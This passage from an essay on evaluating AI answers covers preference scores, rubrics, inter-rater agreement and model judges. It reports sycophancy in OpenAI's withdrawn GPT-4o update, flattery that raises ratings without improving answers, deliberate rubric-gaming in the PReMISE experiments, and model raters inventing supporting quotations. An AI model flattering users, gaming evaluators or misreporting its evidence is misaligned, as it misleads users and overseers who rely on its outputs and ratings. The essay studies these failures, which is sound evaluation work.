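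The size of a difference reflects how consistently raters choose, not how much better they think the chosen answer is. Suppose two answers are identical except for a misspelt word in one. Nearly everyone may pick the other, which gives a difference of about 3, although no one thinks the mistake matters much. An answer that clearly warns about bleeding might win only 59% of the time because many raters don't know how serious the risk is.

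The assumption that odds multiply can also be false. It implies that if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time, which researchers can check. Sometimes no scale fits at all. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the formula predicts an even split for every pair.

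Anyone who reads $u$ as a measure of quality needs a further argument, either that raters' errors tend to cancel out or that being preferred is what makes an output better. The formula is equally compatible with both views, so a good fit to the data supports neither.

### What pooling hides

The formula gives each answer a single score, however much the raters differ. Suppose A is the longer ibuprofen reply, with its list of signs of bleeding, and B is the blunt four-line warning. Of the raters, 60% like detail and choose A with probability 0.95. The other 40% like brevity and choose B with probability 0.95. The overall win rate for A is

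$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$$

and the difference in $u$ is ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36. A population in which every rater mildly prefers A, and chooses it 59% of the time, gives exactly the same result.

No one in the divided population has a mild preference. The difference is 2.94 for the people who like detail and −2.94 for those who like brevity. The pooled figure also differs from the weighted average of the two, which is about 0.6.

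A developer would want to treat the two populations differently. If everyone mildly prefers the longer reply, sending it to all patients disappoints no one very much. In the divided population, sending it to all patients would give 40% of them a reply they would reject 19 times out of 20, so letting patients choose the length would be better.

Collecting more labels won't reveal the division if each rater judges the pair only once and the developer knows nothing else about the raters. Asking the same raters again would reveal it because, assuming they don't simply remember their first choice, raters in the divided population would repeat it 90.5% of the time, compared with 51.6% in the uniform one.

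The pooled score also depends on whom the developer recruits. If 40% of the panel liked detail and 60% liked brevity, A would win 41% of the time and the difference would be −0.36. The ranking would reverse even though the answers and each rater's preferences stayed the same. Someone who believes that preferences constitute quality must therefore say which mix of raters sets the standard.

### Approval that rises without improvement

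Developers use preference labels to train models to write answers that raters will choose more often. Suppose that, after training, a model's win rate against a fixed set of older answers rises from 50% to 75%, a gain of 1.10 in $u$. That gain could come from stating the risk of bleeding more plainly, but it could instead come from telling patients how thoughtful their questions are, adding paragraphs that make an answer look thorough, or making false claims sound convincing.

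Most people who learned that flattery had produced a gain in ratings would say that the answers hadn't improved. The argument from exploitation starts from this judgment. If a better answer were simply one that raters actually prefer, it would be a contradiction to say that flattery made raters prefer the new answers without making the answers better. That doesn't seem contradictory, and it often seems true. The judgment therefore presupposes some standard beyond raters' actual responses.

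OpenAI had to make such a judgment in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because of sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not report an experiment that separated their effects.

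Before launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". It completed the release on 25 April and began rolling it back three days later.

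OpenAI clearly didn't think that users' approval had made the new answers better. The standard it used instead is less clear, because its two statements appeal to several. The shorter, earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The longer one notes that the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and also mentions the risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health.

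These standards depend on people in different ways. Long-term satisfaction is another response from the same users. The Model Spec is a set of rules that OpenAI adopted and could change. But whether a reply encourages someone to do something dangerous depends on whether the act is dangerous, which neither users nor OpenAI can decide. The case is therefore evidence that quality differs from the approval OpenAI measured, but it doesn't show that quality is independent of all human responses.

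Not all users approved of the update either. In the two days after the release, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback and concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, so some of the evidence against the update may have come from users.

A model might praise every business plan it sees. Its users would be delighted, and they would stay delighted even if some of them lost their savings, because they would blame the market. It is hard to believe that the praise would be good advice just because no one complained. The argument is less convincing when only tone is at stake. A friendly opening remark that pleases everyone and misleads no one may make a model's answers a little better.

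### Counting only informed and uninfluenced responses

People who tie quality to raters' dispositions can reply that the standard is what raters would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and hadn't been manipulated, rather than what they actually approve of. Someone who discovered that the model praises every plan would probably stop preferring its praise. On this view, flattery raises approval without improving the answers because the extra approval would disappear under those conditions.

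The reply appeals to ideal judges, who are hard to describe without assuming what a good answer is. It is especially hard to decide which influences on them to exclude, because every answer influences the people who read it. An explanation of how ibuprofen irritates the stomach may turn a rater against the warm answer, and a compliment may win the rater over. It would be circular to exclude only the compliment because it leads raters away from the better answer.

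A less circular approach is to ask whether the influence would work just as well if the answer's claims were false. Praise pleases people whether or not their plans are good, and a confident tone can make a wrong dose sound as convincing as the right one. A developer can test for this by giving a model sound and unsound business plans and checking whether the praise changes. The test requires facts about the plans but no verdict on which answer is better. It doesn't apply to a friendly greeting, which is neither true nor false, so someone still has to decide whether the greeting's charm distorts the rater's judgment or makes the answer better.

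Requiring raters to be informed again raises Enoch's question of why informed responses should count for more. A defender of dispositions can reasonably answer that the risk of bleeding makes the warm reply worse only because people care about not bleeding. This answer leaves open whether "better overall" depends on what people care about, but it means that raters who don't know about the risk can be wrong even by their own standards.

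OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction can be seen as a practical version of the reply. Waiting gives users a chance to discover the flattery, but they may not. The people who lost their savings and blamed the market were satisfied in the long term. They never had an informed preference, so long-term satisfaction would be a poor substitute for one.

Suppose that 70% of raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one, but only 45% still choose it after learning that the model gives everyone the same compliments. Both sides of the dispute can treat the second figure as the better guide to quality. They would disagree if 70% still preferred the flattering answer after learning everything relevant. Those who think raters' dispositions determine quality would then have to accept that the flattering answer was better, while their opponents could say that the raters were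 still wrong.

### What lay ratings of emotional support leave out

Emotional support is a useful test of what ratings capture, because a comforting reply can also contain doubtful claims about other people. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from ordinary readers with judgments from clinically trained annotators. The study used 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times: once without instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

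The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours and used a statistical analysis to sort them into three groups. "Soothe" covers comfort, reassurance and affirming the person's worth. "Reframe" covers offering another way to understand the situation, including gentle disagreement about who is to blame. "Endorse" covers agreeing with the person's interpretation of events or moral judgments, and also intensifying their emotions. The reply "They clearly don't respect you" endorses an interpretation by stating someone else's motives as fact. For each behaviour, a rater decides whether it is present and, if so, scores its strength from 1 to 4.

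Two model judges applied this scheme to 8,930 replies. The friend and therapist versions were both more soothing than the default. The friend version also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the reverse. The friend version scored a modest 0.3 or so standard deviations higher on endorsement than the therapist version.

Chi and colleagues used the replies to 30 of the posts for the comparison with people. Two annotators from a university counselling programme each coded 60 replies. Another 94 adults in the United States each read one post and its three replies, in random order and without knowing that a model had written them. These adults applied a simplified version of the scheme and rated how helpful and desirable each reply was on a scale from 0 to 4. Because they rated the replies and didn't choose between them, the study didn't collect preference labels in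 the strict sense.

The table shows how well the groups agreed. The kappa in this study penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The intraclass correlation is low when scores depend more on the rater than on the reply. Both can be read on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last two columns compare the lay raters' majority judgment with the experts' judgment in cases where both experts agreed.

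| Behaviour | Expert with expert (kappa) | Lay average with expert average (kappa) | Individual lay raters (intraclass correlation) | Present cases that lay raters found | Absent cases that lay raters recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters therefore missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. They also rated the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default. Chi and colleagues conclude that preference-based evaluation can miss behaviour that reinforces someone's view of a distressing situation, because a supportive manner can hide it.

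The headline figure overstates the evidence for a blind spot specific to endorsement. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%, which includes the 67% for reframing. The experts also found endorsement hard to judge. They agreed with each other no more than the lay average agreed with the expert average, although averaging evens out individual quirks and so favours the second comparison. Each model judge agreed better with the expert average, at 0.63 and 0.65, but averaging favours that comparison too.

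Similar helpfulness ratings don't show that people are indifferent to endorsement. Under a criterion set in advance, the friend and therapist versions counted as equivalent if their ratings differed by less than half a point, which is a generous margin on a scale from 0 to 4. The estimated difference was 0.10, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.27. Because the versions differed only modestly in endorsement, raters could have cared about it quite a lot and still rated them similarly. Comparing ratings of individual replies with strong and weak endorsement would be a more direct test, and asking people to choose between two replies might reveal preferences that the ratings missed.

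The study's results support the conclusion that a high helpfulness rating is poor evidence that a reply avoids endorsing doubtful claims. They don't show that lay raters were wrong about which replies were helpful. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone really has treated the user unfairly, and they didn't measure how replies affected anyone's emotions or behaviour.

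Even this is a problem for the idea that informed raters set the standard, because the lay raters had definitions and were looking for the behaviour. A rubric may not be enough to inform raters. Someone may have to point to the sentence that presents a guess about another person's motives as fact, and whoever does so must already have noticed it.

### Rubrics made from preferences, and preferences judged by rubrics

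Chi and colleagues used a rubric to find what raters had missed. Other researchers use preference labels to write rubrics or test them. Someone who uses a rubric to criticise preference labels, and defends the rubric by showing that it predicts preference labels, may be arguing in a circle.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) describe a method that derives general rubrics from preferences. They took 1,000 pairs of answers from each of four datasets. For each pair, a language model listed five to 15 criteria that distinguished the preferred answer from the other. The method then repeatedly grouped similar criteria and rewrote each group as a single criterion. In one dataset, this reduced 3,151 criteria to 711. Of these, 40 had enough support from the original pairs to be candidates for a final rubric of 20 criteria.

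Roy and colleagues tested the rubrics on separate pairs of answers, up to 3,000 per dataset. Model judges using the first version picked the preferred answer 65.0% of the time. The researchers then kept only criteria on which preferred answers usually scored higher, and accuracy rose to 68.6%. This step can remove a criterion such as length, which may distinguish many pairs even though the longer answer is preferred only about half the time.

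This test isn't circular, because the rubrics could have failed to predict the new choices. With the smallest of the three judges, the improved rubric did worse than no rubric. A successful prediction shows that the rubric captures a pattern in the labels, but not that the preferred answers were better. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, contains the preferences of a language model rather than of people.

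Another of their experiments shows that ordinary preferences may reveal little about a rubric's weaknesses. For each criterion, a model wrote 500 answers that were meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A model judge scored them from 0 to 10, and a third model, which couldn't see the scores, decided whether each answer that scored at least 7 was genuine or an exploit. With the original rubrics, 46.4% of attempts succeeded. Roy and colleagues then revised the wording, for example by specifying what not to reward or by capping the score of answers with certain faults. The success rate fell to 36.0%, but the rubrics' accuracy at predicting preferences barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%.

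The exploit figures are also uncertain. When three people checked the third model's work, the majority agreed with 72.7% of its exploit labels. The experiment still needs a standard other than the judge's score, because an exploit is by definition an answer that scores well without deserving to.

Tkachenko and colleagues build their rubrics without preference labels. They keep the one of five drafts whose criteria best separate answers by GPT-5.1 from those by a much weaker model, on the assumption that the stronger model usually writes the better answer. This assumption replaces the labels used in PReMISE. It is reasonable for these two models, but it doesn't completely avoid circularity, because people judge which models are stronger partly by preferences and rubric scores.

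Tkachenko and colleagues used preferences again to check the finished rubrics. On four benchmarks, they ranked the same answers with generated rubrics and with expert-written ones, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.428, where 1 would mean the same order. On a fifth benchmark, people preferred the answer with the clearly higher rubric score in 59.8% of cases. The best rival method reached 59.3%, too close to show a real difference. The benchmark's creators had deliberately chosen difficult pairs.

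Tkachenko and colleagues regard preferences as often "coarser/noisier" than rubric scores, which suggests that they would trust the experts' rubrics if the two conflicted. But they excluded one benchmark's chemistry tasks because some of the experts' criteria were vague and others were inconsistent about numerical precision. To decide this, they had to rely partly on their own understanding of what makes a good criterion.

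The circularity between rubrics and preferences is harmless if the aim is only to describe or predict what a group prefers. A company that wants to know which style its customers like can derive a rubric from some of their choices and test it on the rest. The circularity can also be harmless when rubrics and preferences are used to correct each other, if evidence independent of both supports the corrections. Physicians might learn from patients' choices that their rubric neglects clarity, and a comprehension test could confirm this. They might then find, using the rubric, that patients had overlooked a dangerous interaction, which they could check against medical evidence.

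Learning a criterion from raters' choices becomes a problem when someone uses the agreement between the criterion and the choices as evidence that both are right. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two replies 70% of the time. A method that learns from their choices produces the criterion "has a warm tone", which then predicts 70% of their choices on new pairs. This is no more evidence that raters were right to prefer warmth than the original labels were. The criterion also couldn't expose a bias towards warmth, because it was learned from choices that had that bias.

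Predicting preferences is an especially weak test of criteria that rarely apply but are important when they do. If 2% of pairs involve a dangerous drug interaction, a rubric that ignores such interactions can lose at most two percentage points of accuracy, even if raters always choose the safer answer. If raters often choose the dangerous answer because it is friendlier, adding a safety criterion may make the rubric predict their choices less accurately.

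Roy and colleagues say that PReMISE isn't meant for rubrics whose aims should override preferences, such as minimum standards of safety. Criterion (b), on bleeding, belongs in such a rubric. If raters prefer the reply without the warning, criterion (b) will predict their choices badly, but that is no reason to remove it.

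## What inter-rater agreement measures

Criterion (b) can override raters' preferences, but raters still have to decide which answers meet it. Researchers usually defend those verdicts by reporting inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same verdict on the same answers.

The simplest measure is the percentage of answers that two raters rate the same. It is hard to interpret because raters sometimes agree by chance. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example of two observers who agree on 68% of cases even though knowing one observer's rating would not help predict the other's.

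### The same percentage with different kappas

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, asks how much better two raters agree than they would by chance. Let $p_o$ be the share of answers on which they agree. Let $p_e$ be the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportions of "met" and "not met" but assigned them to answers at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

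The scale is the same as for Fleiss' kappa, with negative values for agreement below the level of chance. Suppose two raters apply criterion (b) to two samples of 100 answers:

| | Balanced sample | Lopsided sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 45 | 90 |
| Both say "not met" | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first says "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
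| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the balanced sample, each rater passes half the answers. If they did so at random, they would both pass 25% of the answers and both fail 25%, so they would agree on 50%. They actually agree on 90%, which is 40 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.80.

In the lopsided sample, each rater passes 95% of the answers. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Each rater fails five answers, but they never fail the same one. A developer looking for answers that get the risk of bleeding wrong would therefore have ten to check, each failed by only one rater. A third rater who marked every answer "met" without reading it would agree with each of the others 95% of the time, while they agree with each other only 90% of the time.

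Real data can be just as lopsided. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used three small language models to judge whether answers from medical chatbots suggested lab tests or a specialist. Two of the judges, Llama and OLMo, agreed on 97.58% of answers, with a kappa of 0.000. OLMo and Qwen agreed slightly less often, on 96.24%, but their kappa was 0.375. The percentages are high because all three judges marked nearly every answer "false". Only OLMo and Qwen overlapped noticeably on the few answers they marked "true".

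Kappa can be low even when the raters are careful. Suppose every answer has a right verdict, and two raters make independent mistakes on 5% of answers each. They will agree on about 90.5% of any sample. If half the answers meet the criterion, kappa will be about 0.81. If 95% do, it will be about 0.45, and if 99% do, about 0.14. The raters are equally accurate in all three cases, but in the last one their mistakes far outnumber the answers that actually fail.

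Kappa depends on both the raters and the sample, so researchers can raise an agreement figure by choosing answers that differ more from each other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports agreement on 300 samples of model behaviour, selected in a way that spread the scores widely, and warns that the figures apply only to that subset.

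Fixed pass marks have the same weakness. Many papers call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial", following a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that the scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. He proposes stricter minimums, up to 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a system may be deployed. But two raters with 5% error rates would reach 0.80 on the balanced sample and fall well below it on the others, even though their accuracy is the same.

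### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa is for exactly two raters. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number, even if some of them skipped some answers. It asks whether the labels for one answer resemble each other more than labels picked from anywhere in the data:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average difference between labels that different raters gave to the same answer. $D_e$ is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from all raters' labels. For the two samples above, alpha is 0.80 and −0.05, almost the same as kappa.

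The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two ratings. For scores from 1 to 5, the measure could be the square of the gap, so that a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Basic kappa counts both disagreements equally, although weighted versions exist.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It asks how much of the variation in the scores comes from the answers:

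$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The first variance reflects differences between the answers' typical scores. The second arises because some raters are stricter than others, and the third covers everything else, such as lapses of attention and differing opinions about particular answers. If one rater always gives two points less than another, their scores are perfectly correlated, but the ICC is below 1 because an answer's score depends on who graded it. For example, if the variance between answers is 4, the estimated variance between these raters is 2 and the ICC is 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67.

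Averaging the scores of $k$ raters divides the second and third variances by $k$, so the ICC of an average is higher than the ICC of a single rater. Papers don't always make clear which one they report. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, and the ICC for the average of all nine was 0.996. The difference hardly matters there because the raters agreed so closely. But if nine raters each had an ICC of only 0.30, their average would still have an ICC of 0.79, and a paper that reported only the 0.79 would make the individual raters look much more consistent than they were.

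### What agreement and disagreement can establish

High agreement can show that a rating procedure is reproducible within a population of raters. If several physicians independently apply criterion (c) with the same guidelines and agree closely, other physicians like them would probably give similar verdicts on similar answers. This matters because a score that depends on who does the rating is a poor basis for comparing two models. But the result doesn't extend to patients or to physicians with different guidelines, and it doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

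Disagreement can show that some verdicts are wrong. Suppose every item has one right answer and two raters differ on a share $d$ of the items. At least one rater is wrong on each of those items, so their error rates add up to at least $d$ and average at least $d/2$. In both samples above, $d$ is 10%, so the raters' average error rate is at least 5%.

No such bound runs the other way, because raters who share an error agree perfectly. For a yes-or-no criterion, let $s$ be the share of answers on which both raters give the same wrong verdict. Then

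$$\text{average error rate} = \frac{d}{2} + s$$

We can measure $d$ by comparing the raters, but not $s$. If raters agree 90% of the time, their average error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The physicians who all forget that patients don't know what "GI" means have a $d$ of zero, no matter how many confusing answers they approve.

Agreement is better evidence of accuracy if the raters' errors are probably independent. Two raters who each make independent mistakes on 5% of answers will both be wrong on only 0.25%. If they learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook, they could both be wrong on the same 5% and never disagree, although neither would be any more accurate.

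The bound also assumes that each item has one right verdict. Statistical models that infer a hidden true label from several raters' verdicts usually make the same assumption. If an answer could reasonably pass or fail, two raters can differ without either being wrong.

### How reliability limits correlation with an external standard

An unreliable score can't follow anything else very closely. In classical test theory, an observed score $X$ is the sum of a "true score" $T$ and an error $E$. The true score is the average that an answer would receive if the rating were repeated endlessly, and the error is the chance deviation on one occasion. Reliability, $\rho$, is the variance of $T$ divided by the variance of $X$. Let $Y$ be an external standard, such as how well patients understand each answer. If the errors are unrelated to both $T$ and $Y$, then

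$$\text{corr}(X, Y) = \text{corr}(T, Y) \times \sqrt{\rho} \leq \sqrt{\rho}$$

because no correlation exceeds 1. A score with a reliability of 0.49 can therefore correlate with patients' understanding, or with any other standard, at 0.70 at most. Trafimow (2019), in *Drawing Conclusions about Reliability Without Measuring It*, calls it a truism that reliability sets an upper limit on validity, where validity means a correlation of this kind. Averaging several raters raises the limit. Four raters with individual reliabilities of 0.49 produce an average with a reliability of 0.79, which could correlate with the standard at up to 0.89.

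The limit can also change how one reads a disappointing result. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three model judges assessed models' legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other much better (alpha of 0.41) than the people did (0.09), but each judge correlated with the people's average score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges follow a pattern that models share, not human judgment.

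But the average of three people's scores is unreliable when they agree so little. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one person's scores, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with it at no more than about 0.48. Disagreement among the people may therefore explain much of the weak correlation.

The phrase "true score" is misleading, because $T$ is only the average verdict and may be wrong. If a whole panel gives extra points for length, that habit is part of $T$ and raises reliability as much as attention to quality would. The actual correlation can also be far below the limit. A developer could replace raters' judgments of clarity with a readability formula, which gives the same text the same grade every time. Reliability would rise to 1, but the correlation with patients' understanding might fall.

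### Validity without agreement

In 1994 Pamela Moss, a specialist in educational assessment, published an article asking whether there can be validity without reliability. She questioned the requirement that raters score independently and arrive at the same numbers. *Theory Under Construction*, a chapter on the assessment of writing, describes her alternative, which comes from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Experts would read all the material, interpret it and, where necessary, discuss it until they reached a consensus. Moss pointed out that educators already make some of their most important decisions this way, such as whom to hire and who gets tenure.

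Moss later used a teacher's portfolio as an example. In a conventional assessment, readers score each entry without seeing the others or knowing anything about the teacher. This keeps the scores independent, but a reader might mark down a lesson that only makes sense as a follow-up to an earlier one. Moss suggested that expert readers who knew all of the teacher's work might make more valid and fairer decisions.

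Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky faced a similar problem when they developed a national certificate for teachers. Their judges wrote interpretive summaries of each candidate's teaching, which then had to be converted into scores because the programme needed evidence of reliability. Delandshere and Petrosky found the conversion "contrived, somewhat arbitrary, and overly reductionist".

Moss wanted to extend measurement theory, not overturn it. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer to her question, whether there can be validity without reliability, depends on what reliability means. There can be if it means only inter-rater correlations and similar indices, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion, because someone who relies on weak evidence may be right only by coincidence. Li (2003), in *The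 Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, also blames some of the controversy on inconsistent definitions of reliability. According to *Theory Under Construction*, reliability remained a precondition for validity in mainstream measurement theory.

Moss's argument is compatible with the square-root limit, because the limit applies to the procedure's final verdict. If a panel discusses a portfolio and issues one verdict, its members' earlier disagreements don't limit how good that verdict can be. But if a second panel would be as likely as not to reach the opposite verdict, the procedure can't be measuring the teacher's skill. Agreement within the first panel after discussion doesn't show that a second panel would agree, because the discussion was meant to produce agreement and one forceful member may have persuaded the others.

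### Models that share a mistake

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested three model judges using both independent rating and discussion. From transcripts of online maths lessons, they selected 100 moments in which a student had gone wrong. The raters labelled each difficulty as uncertainty, confusion with another problem, the wrong choice of operation, a conceptual gap, or a slip in carrying out a correct method. A sixth label was for transcripts with too little information.

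Two researchers labelled the moments independently and disagreed about 29 of them. If each moment has one right label, the researchers mislabelled at least 14.5% of the moments on average. They then spent about 90 minutes resolving the disagreements, without seeing the models' labels, and the resulting labels served as the reference.

The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, which come from three different companies. They agreed with each other much more than with the reference:

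| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before discussion | 0.588 |
| Each model with the reference | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Each pair of models | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| The models' majority vote with the reference | 0.568 |

The models erred mostly toward "conceptual gap", which was their most common wrong choice for every other label in the reference. The researchers labeled 21 transcripts as having too little information, while each model gave that label to only nine or ten. In one case the student's answer broke off in the middle of a division, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap. A majority vote couldn't correct such errors, because it only helps when the models make different mistakes.

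The study's design explains some of the agreement between the models. Each model's label was the majority result of three runs, which removed some random variation, while each researcher labelled a moment only once before the discussion. The models also received identical instructions with the same 17 worked examples. The reference came from only two people, who may have shared errors of their own, and the sample deliberately included many difficult cases. The study therefore shows that the models departed from this reference in the same direction, but not that they were wrong each time. The interrupted division is more persuasive than the kappas because anyone who reads the transcript can see that it doesn't support a diagnosis.

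Agreement between models can still be informative. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Ahmed and colleagues on ten annotation tasks, in which models that agreed closely with each other also tended to agree with people. A researcher can reasonably treat disagreement between models as a sign that a task is difficult. But as the maths lessons show, agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

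How well raters agree also depends on the question. In a survey of 55 papers about evaluating AI agents, Caban and three models from different companies independently classified each paper. Alpha was 0.834 for which agreement statistic a paper reported, which is usually printed in the paper. It was 0.536 for whether that statistic suited the way the ratings had been collected, which requires judgment.

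The weaker agreement affected the survey's main result. By Caban's own classification, 80% of the papers used an unsuitable agreement statistic, reported one incompletely or reported none. Across all four raters, the figure ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. The raters with the lowest and highest figures must have disagreed about at least 23.7% of the papers, so if each paper has a correct classification, their average error rate was at least about 12%. Caban puts more weight on the simpler finding that 26 of the 55 papers reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance.

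Even the alpha of 0.834 doesn't by itself show that the raters were right. It is more convincing because anyone can check the papers for the statistic. Caban also asked the models to quote the sentence behind each classification, and about 8% to 10% of the quotations didn't appear in the papers. Agreement on the labels can therefore be high even when some of the supporting quotations are invented.

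### Agreeing with people as well as people agree with each other

Researchers often argue that a model judge is valid because it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) supports its use of model judges by reporting kappas with human experts of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three tasks, each within the range for pairs of experts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares a kappa of 0.71 between judge and people with 0.76 between people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) classifies a judge as "human-like" if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801.

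The comparison is useful if the aim is to replace one rater on a panel with a model and keep roughly the same level of agreement. It is also relevant if people's verdicts are the standard, as in "preferred by most of this panel". It is incomplete for criteria (b) and (c), which raters can get wrong.

A judge can easily match human agreement if people hardly agree. The figures for judge-human and human-human agreement may also measure different things. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge correlated at 0.715 with the average score of 16 experts, while pairs of individual experts correlated at only 0.158. As in the study of emotional support, averaging favours the first figure. If every pair correlated at 0.158, a single expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation was still considerably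 higher than that, though by a smaller margin than the published comparison implies. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* has a similar mismatch, because it compares its judges with the combined labels of five experts but compares the experts with each other in pairs.

Even a fair comparison of agreement rates can hide whether a rater's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose two physicians apply criterion (b) to 100 answers, and each misjudges five, with no overlap, through momentary lapses that follow no pattern a model could learn. They agree on 90 answers. A model judge misjudges five others, so it also agrees with each physician on 90 and has the same error rate. But the judge's five mistakes are the only five warm replies in the sample that leave out the risk of bleeding, and it passes all of them. A model trained on this judge's scores may learn to write the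 replies that criterion (b) was meant to exclude.

Similarly, the models in the maths study agreed with the reference about as well as the two researchers initially agreed with each other, so they would have passed a test of this kind. Yet a tutor who relied on the models' labels would often reteach an idea the student already understood.

Researchers can detect such a pattern by checking how many answers the judge and the people disagree about, which ones, and in which direction. This won't reveal biases that the judge shares with the people, and a judge trained on human preferences may well have acquired some of theirs. Baltes and colleagues advise that combining several human and model judges with other sources of data increases confidence in the findings but doesn't prove that any one judge is valid. They also mention a more radical objection from interpretivists, who deny that comparing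 an analysis with another analyst's measures its quality. On that view, two people who label the same transcript differently may both have done it well.

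## When raters disagree: error, ambiguity or several correct ratings

Two physicians apply criterion (b) to an answer that says warfarin and ibuprofen "can interact", and one passes it while the other fails it. One of them may have misread the answer, or the criterion may be too vague to settle whether "can interact" states a risk of bleeding. Each verdict may also be correct by its own rater's standards. An agreement statistic is the same in all three cases. We can use disagreements to infer a minimum error rate for raters only if every answer has one correct verdict.

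### Inferring a hidden true label

The best-known method for telling accurate raters from inaccurate ones assumes that each item has a single correct rating. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, which often contain errors. It estimates each observer's error rates when the true answers are unknown.

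The Dawid–Skene model gives every item a hidden true label. When the true label is $c$, rater $w$ gives verdict $k$ with a fixed probability:

$$\Pr(\text{rater } w \text{ says } k \mid \text{true label is } c) = e^w_{kc}$$

For a yes-or-no criterion, each rater therefore has two error rates, one for passing answers that should fail and one for failing answers that should pass. The model also assumes that, given the true label, raters err independently of each other. An algorithm starts from a guess at the labels, usually the majority verdicts, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

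The result can differ from the majority rating. Suppose half of all answers meet criterion (b). A rater who is 90% accurate passes an answer, and two raters who are each 60% accurate fail it. The odds that the answer meets the criterion are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 4 to 1, so the model gives it an 80% chance of meeting the criterion.

It may seem mysterious that anyone can learn a rater's accuracy without an answer key. A simple case shows how it works. Assume that each rater is equally accurate on passes and fails, and let $a_i$ be rater $i$'s accuracy. Let $t_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

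$$\text{agreement} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2) = \frac{1 + t_1t_2}{2}$$

Three raters give three such equations, and combining them isolates one rater:

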